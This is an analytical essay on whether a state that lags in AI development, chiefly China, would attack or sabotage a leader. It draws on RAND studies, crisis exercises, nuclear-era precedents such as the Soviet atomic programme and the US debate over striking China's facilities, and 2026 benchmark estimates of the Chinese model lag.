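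China would also struggle to decide when to act. No single event makes an AI project dangerous enough to attack, and the leader could add computing power in steps too small to provoke anyone. For the same reason, there may never be a clear moment when a follower learns that it won't catch up. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia is more careful than it would be if it knew that NATO countries would never shoot.

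### Why RAND's researchers think war unlikely

Patell and Guest observe that writers disagree dramatically about how likely preventive conflict is. They place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end, and Burdette and Demelash at the low end. Burdette and Demelash assume for the sake of argument that rapid progress towards AGI continues, and ask what the political consequences would be.

They expect the pressure to attack to depend on four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different kinds of preventive action would work, what the state would lose by taking them, and whether its leaders believe that conflict with the rival is inevitable. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes these variables in his newsletter. An attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift to leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival and thinks that force would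 prevent this without unacceptable losses.

The first variable includes how long the leading state's advantage would last. In this analysis, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to transform the economy and decide wars, especially if they also expect that change to be quick and the benefits of reaching AGI first to last. A state that expects to catch up therefore has one less reason to attack, but it may still fear what the leading state could do in the meantime.

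The first-mover advantages come from both developing and adopting AGI. A follower could copy a model within months but take years to put it to work in its factories and armed forces. It could also get the model later but put it to use faster, as Mueller thinks Chinese leaders may expect to do. Such a state's lag in model quality would be a poor measure of how threatened it feels.

Burdette and Demelash also judge that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one. A leader would have no reason to defend a monopoly that nobody could break, so an attack to preserve one requires a rival that is catching up. This is compatible with the finding that durable advantages make attacks more likely, provided that an advantage is open to challenge early on but lasts once a state has secured it. Each side would then see the early months as its last chance to act.

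Their low estimate of war differs from Delaney's 42% partly because his figure also counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage that delay American AI by six months. China could carry out such a campaign without starting a war, so both estimates could be right.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for judging whether an early lead in AI brings temporary gains or advantages that reinforce themselves. It raises the possibility that AGI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies in ways that would let a leader turn an early advantage into a decisive one. If so, a follower that copied the leader's model might still not recover its own economic position.

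Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two political scientists writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, assume instead that the major powers will reach important AI milestones at about the same time. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models compete well with Western ones on key benchmarks despite export controls. They argue that even if one country took a temporary lead, no one would be sure how large it was or how long it would last, and that this uncertainty would discourage dramatic moves. That is plausible for a country deciding whether to exploit its lead, but a country that is behind might respond to the same uncertainty by fearing that the lead is large and lasting.

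Vaynman and Volpe also assume that breakthroughs will be fairly visible, because private companies lead the field and have commercial reasons to publicise their work. They make both assumptions as part of an argument about arms control and do not test them. They concede that visible commercial work could help conceal military projects.

### Reassuring a rival that expects to recover

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, replying to critics of MAIM, deny that states could trust a rival that had superintelligence. Patell and Guest agree that the United States would have difficulty making a credible promise in the hardest case, where everyone is certain that it alone will have such AI.

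They identify two main difficulties. First, a penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, intentions can change, because new officials take over and existing ones may grow more ambitious as dominance becomes achievable. For example, an American president might publicly promise to respect China's sovereignty, and would lose face by breaking the promise. But an aggressive president could make the same promise and break it after gaining a decisive advantage. The promise reassures China only if even an aggressive president would lose more than he could gain by breaking it.

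The prospect of catching up makes this problem more manageable, because the promise has to hold only until the rival recovers. Patell and Guest note that the rival might also recover through strengths outside AI. Countries usually keep their promises to each other because they expect to deal with each other again, and a country that is cheated can respond later. The rival would lose that ability only if the American advantage were permanent. But a leading country whose advantage is about to expire may feel pressed to use it, particularly if it thinks that using it once would make it permanent.

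In more realistic cases, a rival would be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether the United States would use it to trample anyone. If the rival gives each of these an even chance and treats them as independent, it sees a one in eight risk of being trampled. If it also thinks it has an even chance of catching up in time, the risk falls to one in sixteen. Each of the other three doubts also halves the risk in this example, and a modest reassurance might be enough to deal with what remains.

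Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern American AI models' behavior. Delaney considers a stronger version, in which the AI must also block any attempt to build a successor without this safeguard, though he suspects that the United States would be reluctant to accept such a strict limit. Giving up military options to calm a rival has some precedent. At points during the Cold War, the United States arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war.

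### Other reasons to hold back

Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives the strongest reason to think that catching up may matter little. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with either of theirs, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country in its position would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless it had a strong ally.

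Fearon compares a major war in the pre-nuclear world to a wrestling match, where size and skill decide the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. The side that cares more about the issue can therefore win even if it is weaker. On this view, China could fall permanently behind in AI without facing conquest.

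Lags in AI still matter in Fearon's account of conventional war. AI could improve the targeting of missiles and the penetration of military computer networks, and the first state to exploit it might seize territory that its opponent would not risk nuclear war to defend. Fearon writes that having time to adapt or to use the same AI would help a defender in such a conflict. A lagging state might feel safe at home but still worry about its position in a place such as Taiwan.

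Other researchers doubt that an attack would achieve much. RAND's earliest detailed criticism of MAIM is *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats its objections about targets and intelligence, and adds that there is no obvious threshold for launching an attack. In April 2025, Peter Wildeford and Delaney published *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Delaney's later essay is more open to the idea, and notes that computing power is still highly centralised and relatively easy to sabotage.

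Mueller describes a trade-off between damage and concealment that an attacker would face. Crippling America's AI would take more than a few small strikes, and an attack on that scale would be hard to deny and might bring a military response. An attack small or subtle enough to conceal would probably do less damage. This trade-off would restrain a state that had no prospect of catching up as much as one that expected to catch up within the year.

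Leaders may also hold back because they don't believe in superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction while it remains theoretical and they have no experience of dealing with it. The researchers find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But they think either country might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let the other gain a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

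New evidence could therefore quickly convince a sceptical government that superintelligence is possible. The same evidence could also show that its rival was pulling away, which might end its hopes of catching up. That evidence would not weaken nuclear deterrence, so deterrence looks like a more dependable restraint than disbelief or the hope of catching up.

In an earlier paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took the view that espionage would make any lead short-lived. Rendall and colleagues, who include both of them, later report this view alongside Fearon's arguments as a reason to worry less about a decisive advantage. They add that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

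Any of these reasons could explain why a lagging state has not attacked, and what would probably end its restraint depends on the reason.

| Why the state holds back | What might change its mind |
|---|---|
| It fears nuclear retaliation | An attack that it could deny or keep small |
| It thinks an attack would fail | Better cyberweapons, or a few critical targets that the leader could not replace |
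| It doubts that superintelligence is possible | A convincing demonstration |
| It expects to catch up | Tighter export controls, better secrecy or much faster progress by the leader |

China's present restraint is consistent with all four explanations, but only the one in the last row predicts that restraint would weaken if the leader in AI blocked the ways to catch up and nothing else changed.

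A state might also find a way to live with being behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the development of AGI unfolds, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The advice is written for the US government, but it applies at least as well to China. A government that could survive several years of being behind would have less need to attack or to catch up quickly.

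### Beliefs and the effects of racing

Mueller imagines China in the same chapter both as a contented fast follower and as Japan in 1941, when strategic desperation led the government into a disastrous war. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI would feel similarly desperate. China could have the same AI in both scenarios, which differ in whether its leaders think they can recover from coming second.

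Because such beliefs matter so much, Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military and coercive potential when its rival is insecure. He admits that the American government has relatively little influence over how AGI is portrayed, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. Persuading policymakers that AGI will transform the balance of power may strengthen the beliefs that make preventive attacks more likely, but he thinks most people would find it crazy to keep policymakers uninformed.

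American politicians have shown little caution of this kind. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has said whoever wins AI wins. Such language gives a rival reason to think that coming second is worth nothing. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet, but they fear the United States could provoke it into doing so.

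Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that an American race to superintelligence would raise the risk of war, as well as the risks of losing control of the technology and undermining liberal democracy. Their case assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. If followers could always catch up in time, that advantage would not exist, and the reason to attack would disappear along with much of the reason to race. Their argument is therefore strongest against people who say that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. A government that keeps telling voters this will find it hard to convince Beijing that China would be safe if it came second.

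In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a quicker race would help. Kreps thinks it might, if it is also more transparent, because states would spend less time guessing at each other's capabilities. Brundage argues that rapid competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable. He also warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. A quicker race would also leave a follower less time to recover from a mistake.

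### What players do in an exercise

Crisis exercises require people to make recommendations under pressure, which can expose assumptions that a written study leaves vague. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about the period just after AGI is developed. Participants recommended how the US government should respond to a scenario called Two Moonshots.

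Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to act, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its traditional decision-making processes. This is worrying because those processes give officials a chance to discover that they have misjudged a rival's lead.

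The result is consistent with the idea that people favour stronger action when they expect to lose a lot by coming second. It is weak evidence for anything more specific, because an aggressive response may not involve force and a first-mover advantage may not last. The participants also had their own views of AGI beforehand, and those who already favoured a tough line towards rivals may have been readier to believe in a first-mover advantage. In that case, the belief would not explain the recommendation.

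The exercises also concerned decisions in Washington, while the question of how a lagging state would act today mainly concerns decisions in Beijing. The written studies have a similar weakness, since most of their authors work at American institutions and infer what Chinese leaders would do from general theories of strategy. Delaney treats China as a single actor making coherent decisions, an assumption he considers only somewhat accurate.

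In a more direct test, two groups of players would face the same crisis, but only one group would be told that its country will match the rival's AI within six months. If expected catch-up restrains states, that group should be less willing to attack. The results would be more relevant to the present rivalry if the players knew how Chinese leaders make decisions.

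## What earlier technological lags show

For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its main rival, the Soviet Union, had a huge army and knew it was behind. Soviet leaders responded with espionage and a crash programme to build their own bomb, and never attacked. This is probably the closest precedent for a state that is behind in AI. The people making the decisions also had far more to lose than players in a crisis exercise.

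### The Soviet Union under the American monopoly

Soviet scientists learned in 1940 from a New York Times article that nuclear research was advancing in the United States and Germany, according to a summary of the historian David Holloway's work by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). In September 1941, a Soviet spy in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who also worked at Los Alamos in 1944, supplied key information about implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it starts a chain reaction. By early 1945, Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb*, Soviet intelligence had a clear general picture of the Manhattan Project.

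The Soviet Union could do little with this knowledge while it was fighting Germany. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentii Beria, in charge of a special committee on the atomic bomb. According to *Tempting Fate* (Avey 2019), Stalin told his scientists that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us".

In 1946 the Soviet government set a target date for its first nuclear test. The test took place on 29 August 1949, twenty months late according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, so the target must have been around the start of 1948. Soviet leaders had planned to catch up within two and a half years of Hiroshima, but it took them four.

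Soviet leaders still had to get through the years before they had their own bomb. Stalin feared that the United States would use the bomb to extract concessions, and he thought giving way would invite more pressure. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Americans hoped the Soviets would be more willing to compromise but found them more stubborn. In public, Soviet leaders played down the bomb's importance and campaigned for a ban on it. They also strengthened their air defences.

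The most dangerous confrontation began in June 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The Soviet bomb programme had missed its target date about six months earlier, but Avey attributes the blockade to Western plans for a West German state, which Soviet leaders saw as a threat to their security. To limit the risk of war, they did not seriously interfere with the airlift supplying the city, and they allowed much of the trade between West Berlin and the surrounding Soviet zone to continue. After nearly a year they accepted a political defeat rather than escalate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about three months later.

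We would expect all this from a state that thought time was on its side, but also from one that had other reasons to avoid a war.

### Other explanations for Soviet restraint

The Soviet Union could not have destroyed the American bomb programme even if its leaders had wanted to. It had no strategic air force and no ocean-going navy, and the laboratories and factories were in North America.

The Soviet Union could have tried to hinder an American atomic attack less directly, by seizing the bases the bombers needed. Until mid-1948 the only American aircraft that could carry atomic bombs was the B-29, which had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in as little as two months, which would have deprived the bombers of any bases there. But the Americans planned to fall back to Britain and the area around Cairo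 and Suez and bomb the Soviet Union from there, so an invasion would have made an atomic attack much more likely, even though it would have been harder to carry out.

The American atomic monopoly gave the United States only a limited military advantage. By Avey's count, the arsenal held 2 bombs in 1945, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one weapon. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit its target. Holloway reports that in May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

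Soviet intelligence probably knew roughly how small the American nuclear arsenal was. The Soviet Union also had larger ground forces in Europe to offset the American bomb. The British estimated in March 1949 that the Western powers could muster about ten divisions there, while the Soviet Union had at least thirty in Eastern Europe and well over a hundred more at home. The United States therefore had a nuclear monopoly but not a decisive strategic advantage, and the Soviet Union could tolerate its position for longer than if it had faced thousands of bombs.

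Exhaustion must have mattered too. The war had devastated the Soviet Union, and at first American output per person was about five times as high.

Avey offers a more general explanation that doesn't depend on catching up. He argues that a state without nuclear weapons can confront a nuclear-armed rival as long as it doesn't make a nuclear strike worthwhile. A weak state has more freedom to fight because it poses little danger, while a strong one has to be more careful because its rival might see nuclear weapons as the only way to stop it. The Soviet Union was strong, so Avey would expect it to behave cautiously even without a bomb programme. He admits there is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders weighed the possibility of a nuclear response in their decisions about Berlin.

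The Soviet case shows that a lagging state may avoid a fight while putting enormous resources into catching up. It can't show that the expectation of catching up prevented a war, because there were so many other reasons for peace. Stalin later remarked that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, the Americans might have "tested" theirs on the Soviet Union. This suggests that he thought a longer lag would have been more dangerous, though he was speaking with hindsight, and Soviet leaders had not expected a deliberate American attack in the near future.

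### How long Washington thought it had

American estimates of the lag varied widely. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. They saw this as a reason to seek international control of the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, estimated up to twenty years. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953.

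Bush and Conant were right, but their view did not prevail. According to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, the Americans could not believe that the Soviet Union had succeeded so quickly without Fuchs's help. They had underestimated Soviet scientists and engineers as well as Stalin's determination. An AI company that attributes every close competitor's progress to theft could make the same mistake, and so overestimate how long better security can protect its lead.

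Overestimating the lag may have helped to keep the peace. In Bas and Coe's model, a state with a monopoly waits to attack until its rival seems close to success. By that logic, a government that believed the CIA's estimate would have thought in the summer of 1949 that this moment was still years away. But the United States had demobilised much of its army and had few bombs, so it might not have attacked even with a perfect forecast.

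Talk of preventive war continued after the Soviet test because the American lead had not disappeared. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, or for a third until late December. In April 1950, as Holloway recounts, the American policy paper NSC 68 warned that in four or five years Soviet forces could launch a surprise nuclear strike on American territory. American officials could again see an advantage about to run out. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has discussed American nuclear superiority in this period as a "wasting asset".

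Gentile writes that the idea of striking first was widespread in American planning after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against a powerful American ideal of never throwing the first blow. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said openly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his remarks. Gentile includes strikes on an enemy that appeared to threaten an air attack, so some supporters of the idea had pre-emption in mind rather than prevention.

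The United States responded to the loss of its atomic monopoly by trying to get ahead again. In January 1950 President Truman announced that the country would develop the hydrogen bomb, and it tested a working design in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type in August 1953 and showed in November 1955, three years after the American test, that it could build the full version. A leader that loses one monopoly can try to create another, so a follower may have to decide more than once whether to wait.

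### The American debate before China's first test

In the early 1960s, another follower, China, was getting close to a nuclear bomb. The United States no longer had a monopoly to protect, since the Soviet Union, Britain and France already had nuclear weapons, but the prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed President Kennedy. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected it to be perhaps the worst event of the decade.

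Mao authorised a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. The Soviet Union agreed to help but began to withdraw in 1959, before delivering the promised sample bomb or any of the key components for a plutonium complex. China continued alone and tested its first bomb in 1964. In this case, losing access to the leading country's technology did not stop the follower or drive it to attack.

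To stop China's nuclear programme, American officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks and considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan (Burr and Richelson, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, 2000). According to the head of the US arms control agency, Kennedy wondered aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that a White House meeting in June 1963 touched on an "accidental drop" on them (National Security Archive, *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities*, 2014). An unmarked aircraft or a staged accident, like a cyberattack on a data centre, would have let the United States deny that it had attacked.

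Kennedy hoped the Soviet Union would join in, or at least consent. Its premier, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest when Kennedy raised the subject in 1961, and later approaches also failed. In early 1964 McGeorge Bundy, by then President Johnson's national security adviser, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*.

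By then the case for an attack was weakening. In late 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department official, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not seriously threaten American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr 2014) describes an April 1964 State Department study that judged the Chinese capability too unimportant to justify serious political damage or high military risks. China's ability to recover also made an attack less attractive, since a strike might miss important facilities and China would go on building the bomb afterwards.

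The study's concern about missing something was justified. American analysts expected China to use plutonium, as earlier nuclear powers had done for their first bombs, and they concentrated on a reactor at Baotou. The device that China tested on 16 October 1964 used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. The United States had photographed the plant in 1959, but analysts did not believe it had been running long enough to produce enough for a bomb. If the United States had bombed the reactor, it could have faced the full political consequences of an attack without destroying the source of the first bomb.

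Forecasts of the date were better than in the Soviet case, though they shifted from year to year. A December 1960 estimate gave 1963 as the most probable year for a first test. In 1962 analysts thought the test would probably come after 1963, perhaps several years after. In July 1963 they moved the earliest date to early 1964.

If the pressure to attack depended only on how close the follower was, it should have peaked just before China's test. But in those weeks President Johnson was campaigning for election and wanted to avoid a direct confrontation. Instead, his administration announced on 29 September that the test was coming, to soften its effect on world opinion. Afterwards it looked for ways to slow the Chinese programme through trade controls.

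### Japan in 1941

Japan faced a much more urgent choice in 1941. It was fighting a long war in China and bought most of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina that July, the United States froze Japan's assets, and the oil shipments stopped. Japan's leaders already feared gradual decline relative to the United States. Now their oil reserves would last perhaps two years, less if the fighting spread, and every month of negotiation used up fuel they would need for a war. In December they attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of South-East Asia.

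Controls on AI chips resemble the oil embargo in that a rival cuts off something the lagging state cannot quickly replace. Both can convince leaders that waiting will make them weaker. But chips keep working for years, so a state that loses access to new ones does not have a reserve that runs out on a known date, as Japan did with oil. China also makes some chips of its own. Japan could hope to capture oilfields, but an army that captured a chip factory would still need foreign machines and materials to keep it running. The United States also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in 1941. Chip controls would come closer to the Japanese case if Chinese leaders believed that the race would be decided by a particular date.

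### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The cases so far are a small selection, and anyone choosing them knows how they ended. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tried to avoid this problem by collecting every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a state without nuclear weapons. They tested four explanations statistically, and they describe their study as the first of its kind to use a large number of cases.

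In a pre-publication version of their 2010 paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme if they thought that country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter them. In the published version, an attack or serious planning for one was more likely if the two states had fought each other before, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and reproduced the result for earlier fighting, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the choices behind the data.

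The finding about retaliation doesn't apply directly to the United States and China. None of the targets could retaliate with a nuclear weapon, so the study provides little evidence about whether the threat of nuclear retaliation would deter an attack. Fuhrmann also writes, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, that the United States held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe.

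In most of the best-known attacks on nuclear programs, a state with nuclear weapons was trying to stop another from getting them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. This pattern fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. But a dataset limited to targets without nuclear weapons excludes attacks on established nuclear powers, which are the nearest equivalent to China attacking the United States after an American breakthrough.

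States that were behind, or feared that they were, sometimes considered force. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility during the crisis of 1967. Earlier, Britain and the United States feared that Germany would build the first atomic bomb. British commandos tried to destroy a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, Allied aircraft bombed it in 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying its heavy water in 1944.

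The attacks in Norway show that a state can try to catch up with a rival and sabotage it at the same time, as the Allies did. They were already at war with Germany, so another raid carried little extra risk. They also overestimated Germany's effort, since Germany had decided in 1942 not to make a serious attempt to build the bomb. A state in an AI race might similarly overestimate its rival's progress and attack in peacetime, when an attack could start a war.

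Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that a nuclear programme changes the balance of power slowly, which gives rivals both the opportunity and a reason to settle disputes by force before the programme is complete. Their statistical comparison of many countries supports this argument, which again concerns the danger to the state that is catching up.

### How safe it is to expect to catch up

The Soviet bomb was a great success for a follower, but *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2018) argues that copying has become harder since then. Weapons are now so complex, according to the paper, that imitation no longer saves time or money. Many scholars had assumed that latecomers have an advantage because they can use research that others have paid for. The paper compares Germany, which built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, with China, which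 struggled a century later to match American stealth fighters despite global supply chains and cyber espionage.

According to an article in War on the Rocks, very small mistakes can make a modern aircraft fail or leave it vulnerable to enemy countermeasures. Stolen plans don't include all the experience engineers gained from years of finding and correcting such mistakes.

In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Robert Farley objects to the choice of cases. The *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies, whereas stealth required research at the frontier. Japan and the United States had thought of the battleship's design first but built their ships more slowly. Farley suggests precision-guided munitions as a better modern equivalent, because they also combine existing technologies and China seems to have mastered them more effectively than stealth. If he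 is right, the difficulty of copying depends on the kind of technology as well as the period.

Some parts of AI are easy to copy and others are hard. A copied file of model weights works exactly as well as the original on suitable hardware, unlike a copied jet engine. The most advanced chips are much closer to Gilli and Gilli's example of the stealth fighter. Similarly, Soviet spies had supplied a design for the atomic bomb by the end of the war, but the Soviet Union still had to build an industry to produce plutonium, and it had barely enough for one bomb when it caught up.

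The Soviet Union did much worse with microchips. The newsletter AI Under Heaven retells a story from Chris Miller's book *Chip War* in which a Soviet official gave engineers a smuggled American chip and told them to copy it exactly. Miller argues that copying existing technology ensured the country would always be behind.

Suppose that the best chips double in performance every two years and that copying one takes five years. By the time even a perfect copy is ready, it has less than a fifth of the newest chip's performance. A follower that relies on copying never catches up, although it is never more than five years behind.

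Atomic bombs differ from chips because an old design can still destroy a city. Once the Soviet Union had enough bombs and a way to deliver them, better American ones mattered much less. How much a short lag can reassure a state therefore depends on whether AI is more like bombs or chips. If some level of AI is good enough to protect a country, reaching it a year late may be acceptable. But if the side with the better AI at the time wins a war, a constant lag leaves the follower permanently exposed.

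### What a few cases can show about motives

Historical cases can show that something is possible. The Soviet Union endured the American nuclear monopoly for years without attacking, while Japan attacked a stronger rival when it thought its time was running out. But Japan also had an army fighting in China and a chance of seizing the oil it lacked, and the Soviet Union had no way to reach American bomb factories. Isolating the effect of expected catch-up would require two states that differed in that expectation and little else, and the historical record contains no such pair. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that good historians embrace uncertainty and context, which disappoints policymakers who want lessons.

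Motives are also hard to determine because officials hide them. In 1988 Bundy dismissed the White House discussions about attacking China as talk rather than serious planning. Burr and Richelson found from documents declassified later that officials had gone much further than talk. The interview about Kennedy's anonymous aircraft stayed secret until 1994. A Chinese observer in 1964 who knew only that no bombers had come could have concluded that the United States had never wanted to send them.

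## How far behind the leading models the followers run

A mistake as large as the CIA's about the first Soviet bomb is less likely with AI, at least for released models. Anyone can pay to use the best American models and download many of the best Chinese ones, then give them all the same tests. Even so, estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from two to nine months, because they use different tests and ways of counting.

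### How to date a lag

The lag is the time between the first leading model reaching a given level of capability and the first follower reaching it. Many estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of tests, or benchmarks, into one number for each model. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

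The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, between GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 is five months behind if we count from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight if we count from GPT-5. A straight line between the two American models' scores reaches 151.6 in late September 2025, which makes the lag just under seven months.

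Companies release models weeks or months apart, so scores rise in steps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both sides' scores and compare those. A follower that releases a new model every four months slips four months further behind between releases, then recovers with the next one. These swings average out over a longer period. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of fourteen.

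### What the 2026 estimates compare

Epoch AI's shorter and better-known figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind, and its average for January to May 2026 was four months. The best open models are now mostly Chinese, but these figures don't measure China's lag, because they count an American company's open model as a follower and a Chinese company's closed model among the leaders.

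*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks to break into. It concluded that the models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models in most of 2025. The range slightly understates the gap for one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the main simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

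The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models across five fields, from mathematics to hacking. Its statistical method assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. On this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as able as GPT-5. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

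How far GLM-5.2, the other model that AISI tested, lags behind the leading models depends heavily on the test. The Beijing company Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026, and at least three outside groups have compared it with American models. Two of these comparisons are CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a blogger's analysis of a commercial index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

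| Comparison | American model that GLM-5.2 matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, on standard coding tests | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Tests across several fields (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
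| Long attack on a simulated network (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The shortest lag comes from the developer's claim, and the longest from a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, but long tasks are probably closer to the work a government would want from AGI.

Later estimates mostly fall between six and seven months. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months in hacking for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. A September entry gave about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts China's general lag at six and a half months. A December 2026 article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, also gives six to seven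 months, but it starts from Epoch's average and so isn't independent confirmation.

It is hard to say whether the gap is growing. AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Epoch's October figure for the lag is higher than AISI's for short tasks, but the two organisations use different tests. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecast that the lag could reach nine months, partly because American companies had made their models harder to copy.

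### Why rankings move so fast

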